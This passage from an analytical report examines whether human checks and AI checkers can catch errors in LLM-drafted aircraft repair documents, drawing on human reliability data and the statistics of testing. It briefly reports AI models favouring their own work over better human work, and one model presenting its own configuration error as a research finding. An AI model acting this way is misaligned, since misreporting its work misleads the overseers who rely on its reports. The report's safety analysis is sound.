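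The results could well support a different conclusion for each task. Current models may make almost no errors when copying figures from clean text to a job card, but many more when reading scanned drawings or justifying a repair. Job cards would also be much cheaper to test than stress analyses, and are quicker to check.

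## Whether reviewers catch the errors

Errors in a draft do no harm if reviewers find them all before anyone uses it. The view that existing checks are enough depends on reviewers doing so, as does EASA's exemption for AI tools whose output people fully and independently verify. Researchers estimated how often people miss each other's mistakes long before LLMs existed, but those estimates are less precise than they appear.

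### What checkers miss without AI

The best-known figures on how often people miss each other's errors come from the nuclear industry. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) estimates how often plant staff make various mistakes, including failing to notice someone else's mistake. Swain and Guttmann wrote it at Sandia Laboratories, a US government laboratory, for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where its report number is NUREG/CR-1278. The 1980 edition was a draft for comment.

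| Type of check | Estimated chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without written material | 20% |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check that involves taking measurements | 1% |
| Second check of work that someone has already checked | 50% |

The first row includes checks of written lists and procedures, so it is the closest match for a planner comparing a job card with a drawing. Its estimate has a wide range, from 5 to 50 percent.

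The 10 percent figure is best treated as an informed guess. Swain and Guttmann took it from an earlier reactor safety study and kept it because they found no data that justified changing it. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30 and 90 percent of defects, and from their own experience of weapons production. The NRC has since built a newer method on collected data about human error, which it plans to expand.

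The estimates also apply only to errors that a checker can see without interpretation, such as a rivet spacing of 30 mm on the job card and 20 mm on the drawing. If a strength analysis uses the load for a different section of the fuselage, the specialist has to work out which load applies before noticing the error, so the chance of missing it is probably higher than 10 percent.

The factory inspectors found fewer defects when 1 percent or less of the items were defective, when they only watched, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. An engineer who reads through a good AI draft works under much the same conditions.

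### Checkers who trust the writer

People check less carefully when they expect the work to be right. According to Swain and Guttmann, a checker who thinks a colleague is reliable may miss an error in plain view. Checkers can also be more careful when they expect mistakes, which is why Swain and Guttmann halved the usual 10 percent chance of missing an error for a supervisor who checks a novice's work.

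Their estimates for supervisors are more extreme. They put the chance that a worker forgets a single spoken instruction at one in 1,000, and the chance that the supervisor fails to notice at 90 percent. Supervisors seldom check such tasks because staff almost always do them. An AI tool that gets nearly every job card right could easily have the same effect on the planners who check its work.

A check can also stop being independent without anyone intending it. At one assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up the required torque in his own instructions and then watch a colleague tighten the part. Instead, he asked the colleague for the torque. The colleague didn't look at the meter while tightening, and relaxed the wrench when the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed this check would catch nine errors in ten would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of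 ten. A verifier who takes the design load from the AI's summary makes the same mistake as the inspector.

Adding checkers helps less than it would if they missed errors independently. If two independent checkers each missed 10 percent of errors, only 1 percent would get past both. Swain and Guttmann assumed that the second checker misses half of what the first one missed, which leaves 5 percent, and they counted no benefit from a third checker on a routine task. They cite an experiment by Harris and Chaney in which electronics inspectors found 45 percent of defects in the first inspection and about 15 percent more in each of the next two. After the sixth inspection they found almost nothing new. Those inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so people doing routine work might do worse.

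This matters for European repair approvals, because a file with three signatures may have had only one check of the load.

Even an imperfect check of an AI draft is well worth having, as long as the firm doesn't treat it as a perfect one. Swain and Guttmann knew of no case in the work they studied where checking did more harm than good by making workers careless, as some people argue it does. If a checker catches nine errors in ten, the writer would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel out the benefit.

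### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. EASA warns that people may trust AI systems too much or too little. An engineer who trusts them too little wastes time rechecking figures that a program has already verified, while one who trusts them too much may let an error through.

Fluent text probably makes the bias worse, because engineers often recognise hurried work by its clumsy sentences, missing units or inconsistent headings, and then check the figures more closely.

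Errors are harder to catch in long documents because reviewers' attention is limited. A specialist who has found 150 correct figures in a row has less reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The specialist may also run out of time before reaching the appendix, which could contain the load table.

Rare errors are the hardest to stay alert for. If one AI draft in 100 contains a critical error and an engineer reviews two drafts a week, the engineer would receive a draft with such an error about once a year, and might go several years without one. A more accurate tool would make such drafts even rarer.

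*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) lists several examples of reviewers missing AI errors, including a leading law firm that filed documents citing invented cases, and faulty AI-written code that led to a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud service. It also cites research that found invented references throughout the academic literature. These examples show that errors get past professionals, but they cannot provide a detection rate, because nobody counted the errors that reviewers caught.

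The paper's experiment compared results from statistical code written by ChatGPT Codex 5.2, a model OpenAI has since replaced, with those of human participants. On a measure of error, the standard deviation, which shows how widely results vary, was 0.029 for the people and in the billions for the AI. Without the AI's two worst results, it was still 709. A reviewer with a rough idea of the right answer would notice a result that absurd, but might miss the faulty line of code that caused it. In a repair document, by contrast, a load mistakenly taken from the neighbouring section of fuselage would look entirely reasonable.

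None of this evidence measures how many errors an engineer would find in an AI-written stress report. The case for automation bias in repair documents therefore rests on older inspection studies and examples from other professions. The concern is plausible, but nobody can yet quantify it reliably.

### Source links

A firm could require the AI to link every figure in its draft to the exact place in the source. The specialist would then spend less time searching for the source passage and more time comparing the figure with it. The links would also expose some errors immediately, such as a reference to a test report that doesn't exist.

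Reviewers may mistake a link for proof. In a test described in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), an LLM checked a data table containing deliberate errors. It often reported wrong entries as correct and gave page numbers to support them. A link is therefore useful only if the reviewer opens it and reads what is there, and a firm could have its software record whether the reviewer did so.

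Links also don't reveal omissions. To find a missing flight limit, a reviewer has to start with the approved scheme and check that each of its conditions appears on the job card.

### Independent recalculation

Repeating a calculation requires a specialist to take an active part, which reading does not. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a hands-on check has a 1 percent chance of missing an error, compared with 10 percent for a routine check. Both figures are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they concern plant equipment, but the difference fits what Swain and Guttmann report about factory inspectors.

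The specialist should choose the design load from the original data and roughly estimate the rivet loads before opening the AI's draft, because someone who reads the AI's load first may find reasons to agree with it. If the specialist's results disagree with the draft, the specialist can look for the cause.

### Planted errors

A firm could also plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) uses this method to test AI reviewers of research papers, and examines whether the author's identity affects the AI's judgement. Some planted errors change a number, so that a paper reports a speed-up of 2.5 times in one place and 2.25 in another. Others reverse a conclusion or strengthen a claim beyond what the results support.

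A careful reader could find most of these errors from the paper alone, because the altered text conflicts with something else in it. For the dent repair, a firm should also plant errors that leave the file consistent, such as the same wrong load in every calculation.

Planting errors gives the firm a detection rate and makes errors common enough that reviewers expect to find some. The firm needs many planted errors to measure that rate precisely. If reviewers found 36 of 40, the measured rate would be 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 76 to 97 percent. The firm must also keep a register of every planted error and remove them all before release, since one left in a document would be as dangerous as a real error.

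### Two reviewers who work separately

Two reviewers are most useful when neither has seen the other's comments. For example, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used Claude models to decide which studies to include. An engineer who was not an author then decided which to include from random samples of the studies, without knowing what the AI had decided.

The engineer and the AI agreed on 91.4 percent of 322 titles and abstracts, but on only 80.1 percent of 186 decisions that required the full text. The AI had rejected two (3.8 percent) of the 53 records that the engineer would have kept. With so few records, the true rate could be as low as about half a percent or as high as 13 percent. When the two disagree, either could be wrong, so a design firm would need a third person to settle each case.

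Separate reviews also let a firm estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one specialist finds eight errors in a file and another finds six, including four that the first also found. The second specialist found half of the errors the first did, so presumably finds about half of all errors. Since the second found six, this suggests a total of about 12. Together they found ten different errors, so about two are still in the file. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see. For example, two structures specialists with the same training might both miss the load.

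### Trying out the procedure

A trial run of a procedure can expose an error that looks normal on the page. Swain and Guttmann describe a highly skilled operator in a simulated reactor accident who spent several minutes running back and forth along the control panel, looking for a critical switch, because the written procedure gave the wrong four-digit number for it. The operator said afterwards that people tend to trust the written word.

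They found that nuclear plants often released procedures without a trial. Staff then found the errors while using the procedures and told each other about them, but the written text stayed wrong. Similarly, a mechanic who uses experience to work around an error in an AI-written job card could leave it there for the next shift, so the firm needs a quick way for mechanics to report errors.

Swain and Guttmann estimated that any one item in a finished procedure has a three in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that an intended item has the same chance of being missing. These figures do not cover steps that the writer never thought to include, and Swain and Guttmann had no way to estimate how often that happens. A trial is one of the few checks that can find these omissions.

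### AI as the checker

A firm could also use an LLM to check documents. An LLM can compare 200 figures with their sources without the boredom that affects human reviewers, and it can check every draft instead of a sample.

Early results were poor. In the test described in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, the LLM found two of about 61 wrong entries. It caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random pieces of text that did not belong in the table. It missed all seven wrong descriptions of a study's objective, and it did not notice that the researchers had swapped two columns and some of the rows, which put wrong data in 40 cells.

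The test dates from July 2025, and current models would probably do far better. The swapped rows are still a useful warning, because every entry was a real value from a real source but was listed beside the wrong study, which is the same kind of error as using a load from the wrong section of fuselage.

People can also easily overestimate an AI checker if they judge it by how often it agrees with people. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) compared an AI judge with two people on the same 60 test cases from an AI application. The AI agreed with the first person on 80 percent of the cases and with the second on 73 percent.

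Both figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the cases had passed the application's automatic tests, and judges who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Two judges who each approved 85 percent of cases at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The AI's kappa was 0.44 with the first person and 0.15 with the second. Agreement was much stronger in the review of coding research, where the engineer and the AI had a kappa of 0.78 for titles and abstracts and 0.69 for full texts.

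A firm that tests an AI checker on repair documents should report how many of the faulty ones it catches. If 98 of 100 job cards are correct, a checker that approves them all is right 98 percent of the time but misses both faulty cards.

### When the writer and checker are similar

Similar LLMs may share mistakes, and they may also favour their own work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI checker with this preference could approve its own weak fatigue argument or advise an engineer to replace a sound one.

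Epoch's tasks did not include engineering repairs, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Better models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased.

A model can misinterpret its own mistake, as happened in an earlier round of Epoch's tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models but set the limit on their output length too low. As a result, 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra might well have accepted this explanation, but a person who checked the settings would have found the real cause.

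Epoch removed the simple chart-making task from the same tests because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. An AI checker is likewise more credible when comparing a job card with a drawing than when assessing a fatigue argument.

A firm can reduce the risk of shared errors by using a checker from a different developer and hiding which system wrote the draft. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* used a judge from the same model family as the system under test, and acknowledges that this could not rule out shared bias. Using a different developer does not guarantee independent errors, because the models in the image-reading test described earlier shared many mistakes. For figures, an ordinary comparison program is a better second check because it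 does not learn from text.

### Drone waivers with AI on both sides

The writer and the checker may also work for different organisations. In the United States, a company that wants to fly a small drone in a way the rules normally forbid can apply to the FAA for a waiver. The application must explain how the flight will stay safe, so it works as a short safety case.

In *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*, a commentary on a trade website, Evans argues that companies now use AI to draft drone waiver applications and the FAA uses it to help review them. A presidential order of June 2025 gave the FAA 120 days to begin deploying AI tools for this review. According to Evans, the agency uses structured tools with set criteria, and individual inspectors can also ask an approved AI system to compare an application with the rules.

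Applications can wait a long time, and many have been no more than two sentences long, which is far too little to assess the risk. Software could return these short applications on the first day, leaving inspectors more time for the difficult ones. Companies could also check their drafts against the FAA's criteria before they apply.

Evans is concerned that a system trained on past approvals would favour applications that resemble them, even on points where the FAA's earlier practice was inconsistent. Two inspectors might ask their AI tools different questions about similar applications and get different results. An applicant whose application is refused may not learn that an AI system supplied part of the reasoning.

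Omissions shared by the applicant's and the reviewer's LLMs may be a bigger safety problem. Suppose a company wants to inspect a pipeline with a drone, and its LLM leaves the risk of losing radio contact behind a hill out of the application. An inspector then asks a similar LLM whether the application has a safeguard for each hazard it lists. The LLM correctly answers yes, because the radio hazard isn't on the list. To catch the omission, the inspector needs a list of hazards from a source other than the application.

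Testing drafts against the FAA's criteria could make a missing hazard harder to notice. Each round would fix the vague sentences and missing headings that might have made an inspector suspicious, but the hazard would still be missing. Approvals of aircraft repairs could have the same problem if design firms draft with LLMs and the people who approve the data review the drafts with similar models.

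FAA policy requires a person to review AI output, and Evans considers this review essential. An AI tool once put the wrong name in the signature block of a letter Evans had asked it to write. Evans noticed because the name should have been Evans's own, but an inspector reviewing a 60-page application doesn't know the correct contents that well.

### An experiment with licensed engineers

An experiment in which working engineers review realistic repair files would provide the missing evidence. Participants should include DERs and European compliance verification engineers to review the strength analyses, and maintenance planners to review the job cards. Students would be cheaper to recruit, but they lack the experience that helps a specialist recognise an implausible load.

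Researchers would prepare two versions of each file, one written by an LLM and one by an engineer, and plant the same errors in both. The errors should include a wrong rivet spacing, a missing flight limit, a false citation and a load from the wrong section. Researchers would assign the versions to participants at random and, regardless of who wrote the file, tell some that AI wrote it and others that a colleague did. This would separate the effect of the text from the effect of being told who wrote it.

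The participants would need the original sources and about as much time as they get at work. The researchers would record the detection rate for each kind of error, the number of false alarms and the time taken. Other groups could review the same files with source links, a separate recalculation or an AI checker, to find out which helps most per hour.

The experiment would need about 200 planted errors in each group to distinguish a detection rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent with reasonable confidence. If each engineer reviewed five files with one error in each, that would take 40 engineers per group, or somewhat more because some people are consistently better reviewers than others.

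Rare errors would be much more expensive to study, because if only one file in 20 contained an error, the same precision would require about 4,000 reviews per group. Participants might also be unusually alert because they would know they were in an experiment. A large manufacturer could avoid both problems by planting errors in its ordinary work for a year, with its engineers' consent and a final check that removes every planted error before release.

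If engineers working at a normal pace found as many errors in the AI drafts as in the human ones, a firm could reasonably rely on its existing checks for that kind of document. If they found fewer in the AI drafts, the firm would need to qualify the tool or change how it reviews the drafts. Engineers might also miss a wrong load equally often in both versions. The weakness would then be in the review itself, and keeping AI out of the drafting would not fix it.

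## How much error is tolerable and whether it can be shown

Some errors will get past any reviewer, so a firm that uses AI for repair documents has to decide how many it can accept. An airline could not use job cards that were wrong one time in ten, although a chatbot with that error rate can still help someone who treats its answers as suggestions.

### Voting answers and job cards

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) provide a recent measure of accuracy in general use in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. They describe how seven AI services, including ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries, answered common questions from voters before the US midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter into,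 for example, missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day.

Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one time in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). But the nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the website.

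The error rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. A study reported in Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) counted incomplete answers as well as outdated ones, and nearly a third of answers fell short. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine "would be ecstatic", but a maintenance manager would ground the fleet if job cards were right only that often.

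A wrong answer about voting can do real harm, since nobody can vote after the polls close. But the voter who asked can check the answer on an election office's website and decide whether to follow it. A mechanic has to follow the job card and relies on the people who signed the drawing and the analysis.

A rivet hole drilled in the wrong place is permanent and counts as new damage that an engineer has to assess, whereas most bad chatbot answers waste a few minutes. The same error can reach many people through either a manual or a chatbot. If a chatbot gives thousands of voters the same wrong deadline, some of them will have heard the right date elsewhere, but a mechanic seldom has a second source for a rivet spacing.

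### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation has a much stricter standard, under which a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Regulators derived the tolerable failure rate for aircraft systems from accident statistics. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. The European guidance *AMJ 25.1309* uses the same division to give an approximate value to the term "extremely improbable".

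The target suits equipment because engineers can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump breaks, then combine the rates for all the parts of a system. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* has a section on calculating the average probability per flight hour. The target doesn't cover the strength of the fuselage skin, which has its own requirements, so it would not apply to the doubler, let alone its drawing.

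A mistake in a manual also differs from a worn pump because it is present from the day the manufacturer issues the manual, rather than occurring at some rate per hour. The Beech 1900 drawing was wrong for all 19 years, and the danger depended on how often someone relied on it to replace a cable.

Safety engineers do consider such mistakes. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) defined an error as a mistake in specification, design, production, maintenance or operation. It described a method in which analysts start from an unwanted event and look for the errors and equipment failures that could contribute to it. A wrong maintenance instruction could therefore appear in the analysis as a cause, but the analyst would have no table of failure rates for it.

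### Why documents have no numerical limit

None of the American and European repair and maintenance rules described earlier sets a maximum error rate for a manual, a job card or a compliance document. They specify who may approve the text, what data it must be based on and how the organisation must check it.

Aviation made a similar choice for software, which also fails because of mistakes rather than wear. DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, gives no method for predicting reliability from measures such as how quickly engineers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Instead, developers of the most critical software must meet more objectives and have more of the work checked by people other than its author.

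Other industries give statistics a larger role. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing even at its highest safety level. But it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Relying on checks makes even more sense for text than for software. A flight-control program may receive a combination of inputs that nobody tested, but a job card is finished before anyone uses it, so a planner can check every step. If the firm can find the mistakes in a particular card, it doesn't need to know how often the writer makes them.

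The firm does need to know how many errors remain after the check, and a rough calculation is possible.

### A 40-step procedure

Swain and Guttmann estimate that a person writing a procedure has a 0.3 percent chance of getting each step wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that every step of a 40-step maintenance procedure is right is 0.997 to the 40th power, or about 89 percent. About 11 percent of such procedures would therefore contain at least one wrong step.

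If a checker misses one error in ten, the chance that a step still contains an error falls to 0.03 percent. About 1.2 percent of procedures would still contain at least one error.

This counts only incorrect steps. If the writer also omits steps at the same rate, about 21 percent of procedures are faulty before the check and 2.4 percent after it.

Nobody has measured how often AI-written repair procedures get a step wrong, but suppose an AI tool gets 2 percent of steps wrong. About 55 percent of its drafts would contain a wrong step, and about 7.7 percent would still contain one after the same check. The check reduces the share of faulty drafts by less than a factor of ten because many of them have several errors, and the checker has to catch them all.

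The figure for people is uncertain. Swain and Guttmann use 0.3 percent as their standard estimate for maintenance tags and informal lists as well as formal procedures. They put the true value between 0.1 and 1 percent, and the checker's chance of missing an error between 5 and 50 percent. After checking, 0.2 percent of 40-step procedures would have a wrong step if both rates were at their lowest, and 18 percent would if both were at their highest.

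Their estimate also describes procedures that reach the people who use them, so some checking may already be part of it.

Many of these errors would be harmless. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a technician reading a display that shows 1-2-3-4. Misreading it as 1-2-3-5 may not matter, but misreading it as 1-4-2-3 might have serious consequences. If we assume, again without evidence, that one error in ten is critical, roughly one checked procedure in 800 would contain a critical error at the human error rate.

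### When errors are shared

The calculation assumes that the writer and the checker make errors independently. That is often untrue, since a planner and an LLM may both misread the same blurred figure. Swain and Guttmann allow for this by defining three levels of dependence between independence and complete dependence, each with a formula that raises the chance of a second failure after a first. At the high level, for example, the chance is halfway between its usual value and certainty, so a checker who normally misses 10 percent of errors would miss 55 percent.

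The table applies their formulas to the 40-step procedure.

| Dependence between writer and checker | Errors the checker misses | Faulty procedures after checking, 0.3% error rate per step | Faulty procedures after checking, 2% error rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.2% | 7.7% |
| Low | 15% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.7% | 17% |
| High | 55% | 6.4% | 36% |
| Complete | 100% | 11% | 55% |

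A careful writer whose checker overlooks most of the same problems leaves almost as many faulty procedures as a much worse writer with an independent checker. A more independent check could easily be a better investment for a firm than a better drafting model.

Nuclear analysts use minimum values to guard against excessive optimism. NRC training material says that in a first, rough analysis of how operators respond to an accident, the combined chance that several human actions all fail should never be set below 5 percent. An analyst who multiplied three 10 percent chances of failure would get 0.1 percent, and would have to use 5 percent instead, which is 50 times higher. The rule concerns control rooms rather than documents, but a firm that multiplies the miss rates of three signatories is also assuming that the failures are independent.

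One mistake can also cause errors in several steps of a procedure. If an AI tool starts from the wrong revision of a manual, it may get ten steps wrong at once. If errors always came in groups of ten and the average number of errors stayed the same, about 1.2 percent of drafts would be faulty instead of 11 percent. That percentage would look excellent, but each faulty draft would have ten wrong steps.

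The worst case is an error shared between documents. Independent mistakes would affect about 12 in 1,000 job cards, while a wrong figure in the template would affect all 1,000. The average number of faulty cards might be the same if template errors are rare enough, but no airline would consider the two situations equally safe.

### What a perfect test can support

A firm could try to avoid these assumptions by testing the AI tool on many documents, although a tool that makes no errors in a test may have passed by luck. If its true error rate is p, its chance of getting n documents right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask for 95 percent confidence, which means ruling out any error rate that would produce a perfect result less than 5 percent of the time.

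For small rates, this is about 3 divided by n, so statisticians call it the rule of three. A test of 3,000 documents without an error supports a rate below one in 1,000. To support a rate below one in a million, the firm would need to test about three million documents without an error.

If the test finds a single error, the firm needs a longer test, of about 4,700 documents in total with no further errors, to support a claimed error rate of one in 1,000. It also has to set the size of the test in advance, because a firm that keeps testing until the numbers look good can eventually get a good result by chance.

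Few published tests are large enough to provide much evidence about rare errors. Ha and colleagues used 400 questions about the Cessna manual. Even if every answer had been right, the result would have supported only the claim that the error rate was below about one in 130.

The error rate a test can support also depends on whether the firm counts documents or steps. If the 3,000 documents are job cards with 40 steps each, a test with no errors supports a rate below one in 1,000 cards, or about one in 40,000 steps. A firm that tested 3,000 separate steps and found no errors could claim only a rate below one in 1,000 steps, and a tool that got one in 1,000 steps wrong would make an error on about 4 percent of its job cards.

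The rule also has conditions that are hard to meet. The test documents must resemble the ones the firm will really produce, in the same proportions, and the tool must not change after the test. Three thousand cards from one clean, modern manual would be very weak evidence of how the tool handles scanned drawings from the 1980s. The specialists who mark the cards must also find the errors. If they share a mistaken idea about which load applies, they will mark a wrong analysis as correct every time, however large the test is.

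The time specialists have sets a practical limit on how many job cards they can mark. If each card takes half an hour, 3,000 cards take 1,500 hours, which is most of a working year for one person. Three million would take that person almost 900 years.

### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could measure the reliability of such software at the levels aviation needs.

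By the rule of three, a program would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure to support a claimed rate of one failure per billion hours. Running day and night, a single copy would need around 342,000 years, and 10,000 copies would need 34 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around this. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the pace at which engineers find and fix faults, but they showed that these models also need excessive amounts of testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others can outvote one that makes a mistake. In theory, this works extremely well if the versions fail independently. Their earlier paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, found that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that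 the other arguments for it were too weak to take it for granted.

The second point applies to a firm that has one LLM check another. If each misses one error in 1,000, the firm may want to claim that both will miss only one in a million. To support that claim, it would need an enormous test to show that the models' mistakes are unrelated. The evidence so far is that different models make many of the same mistakes.

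Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that we can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. These levels are still useful for documents. If a planner will compare each job card with its drawing, the firm needs to show only that the AI tool and the planner together are good enough, not that the tool alone makes just one error in a billion cards.

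### Tolerances for each task

No authority has set a tolerance for AI-written repair text, so the limits in the table below are a proposal. They count only critical errors and are based on how many could reach the aircraft. The limit is one document in 10,000 for a repair to one aircraft's structure. For an instruction that applies to about 100 aircraft, it is one in a million, because each error could do 100 times as much damage. For search and minor cabin repairs, it is one in 1,000.

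How accurate the AI has to be depends on what share of its errors the checks catch. If they miss one error in ten, the AI can make ten times as many errors as the firm is willing to let through. The last column applies the rule of three.

| Task | Tolerable after checks | Errors the checks miss | Tolerable in the AI's output | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search that opens the official page, which the mechanic confirms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
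| Job card for a reading light, fully checked | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Job card for the doubler, fully checked | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Strength analysis for the doubler, a tenth of the figures checked | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 9,000 | 27,000 |
| Repair instructions for one aircraft, unchecked | 1 in 10,000 | All | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Manual for 100 aircraft, fully checked | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
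| Manual for 100 aircraft, unchecked | 1 in a million | All | 1 in a million | 3 million |

A search tool can return many unhelpful results and still meet its tolerance, because a mechanic who sees the wrong title will search again. An error counts only when the mechanic follows a wrong page that looks right, such as the same procedure for another variant of the aircraft.

The firm could realistically test a tool for the first three tasks. For the fourth, a firm that checks a tenth of the figures would still need to test the tool on 27,000 analyses, compared with 30,000 if it checked none. Few design firms will have thousands of past strength analyses with known correct answers, so for now a specialist should check the whole analysis, especially the choice of load.

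Even with a full check, the firm couldn't run the test it would need for the fleet manual. More checks of the same kind won't help much, but adding different kinds could. If a comparison with the source, a trial on an aircraft and a functional test of the finished system each caught nine in ten of the errors that reached them, the AI would need to get only 999 in 1,000 drafts right. This works for the instructions but not for the justification, because neither the trial nor the functional test would find a fatigue error.

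A firm or an authority could reasonably choose other tolerances. Making them all ten times looser would reduce the number of tests needed to 30,000 for the fully checked fleet manual and to 300,000 for the unchecked one, which is still impractical.

### Whether AI need only match people

Supporters of AI drafting can object that people don't meet these tolerances either. By the rough calculation above, one checked procedure in 800 has a critical error, yet aviation is very safe. They could argue that refusing a tool as good as the people it replaces wouldn't make anyone safer.

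The objection is a good one if the rest of the process stays the same. If an LLM makes no more critical errors than planners do, and another planner checks its job cards as thoroughly as a colleague's, there is little reason to hold it to a stricter standard.

Someone still has to show that the tool is as accurate as people, and the human error rate is mostly guesswork. Swain and Guttmann take only a few of their figures from observation. One comes from twelve experienced inspectors who measured the positions of holes in a steel plate and made nine mistakes in 698 simple calculations, or about 1.3 percent. An AI tool that passes its arithmetic to an ordinary program should easily make fewer mistakes than that, but no comparable count exists for how often people choose the wrong load.

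A firm could compare the common errors made by a tool and by people itself. About 175 documents from each would normally be enough to distinguish a tool that gets 22 percent of drafts wrong from people who get 11 percent wrong. For critical errors at rates of two in 1,000 and one in 1,000, the firm would need more than 23,000 documents from each. A firm can therefore test whether a tool is as good as people at avoiding misspellings, wrong part numbers and skipped steps, but it will mostly have to take this on trust for errors that could bring down an aircraft.

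A model can also do more harm than human planners with the same error rate, because its errors can repeat across airlines. Planners at 20 airlines make different mistakes, while a model used by all 20 may misread the same kind of table at every one. Manufacturers' manuals already carry this risk, as the Beech drawing did, but job cards mostly don't.

AI could also prevent errors people make when using a document. Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone working through a long procedure has a 1 percent chance of skipping any given step, or 0.3 percent if each step has a box to tick and the person uses the boxes properly. Over 40 steps, the boxes would cut the chance of skipping at least one step from 33 percent to 11 percent. An LLM that turned a dense narrative procedure into short steps with boxes could therefore do more good than harm, even if it occasionally introduced a mistake. The two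 kinds of error need to be weighed differently, though, because mechanics skip different steps on different aircraft, while a wrong torque value on the card would be applied to every aircraft.

The objection fails when the firm also wants to drop the check. If writers get 0.3 percent of steps wrong and a checker catches nine in ten of those errors, 1.2 percent of 40-step procedures will still contain a wrong step. If an AI tool makes errors at the same rate as the writers and nobody checks its work, 11 percent will. To replace both the writer and the checker without making the procedures worse, the tool would have to make a tenth as many errors as the writer.
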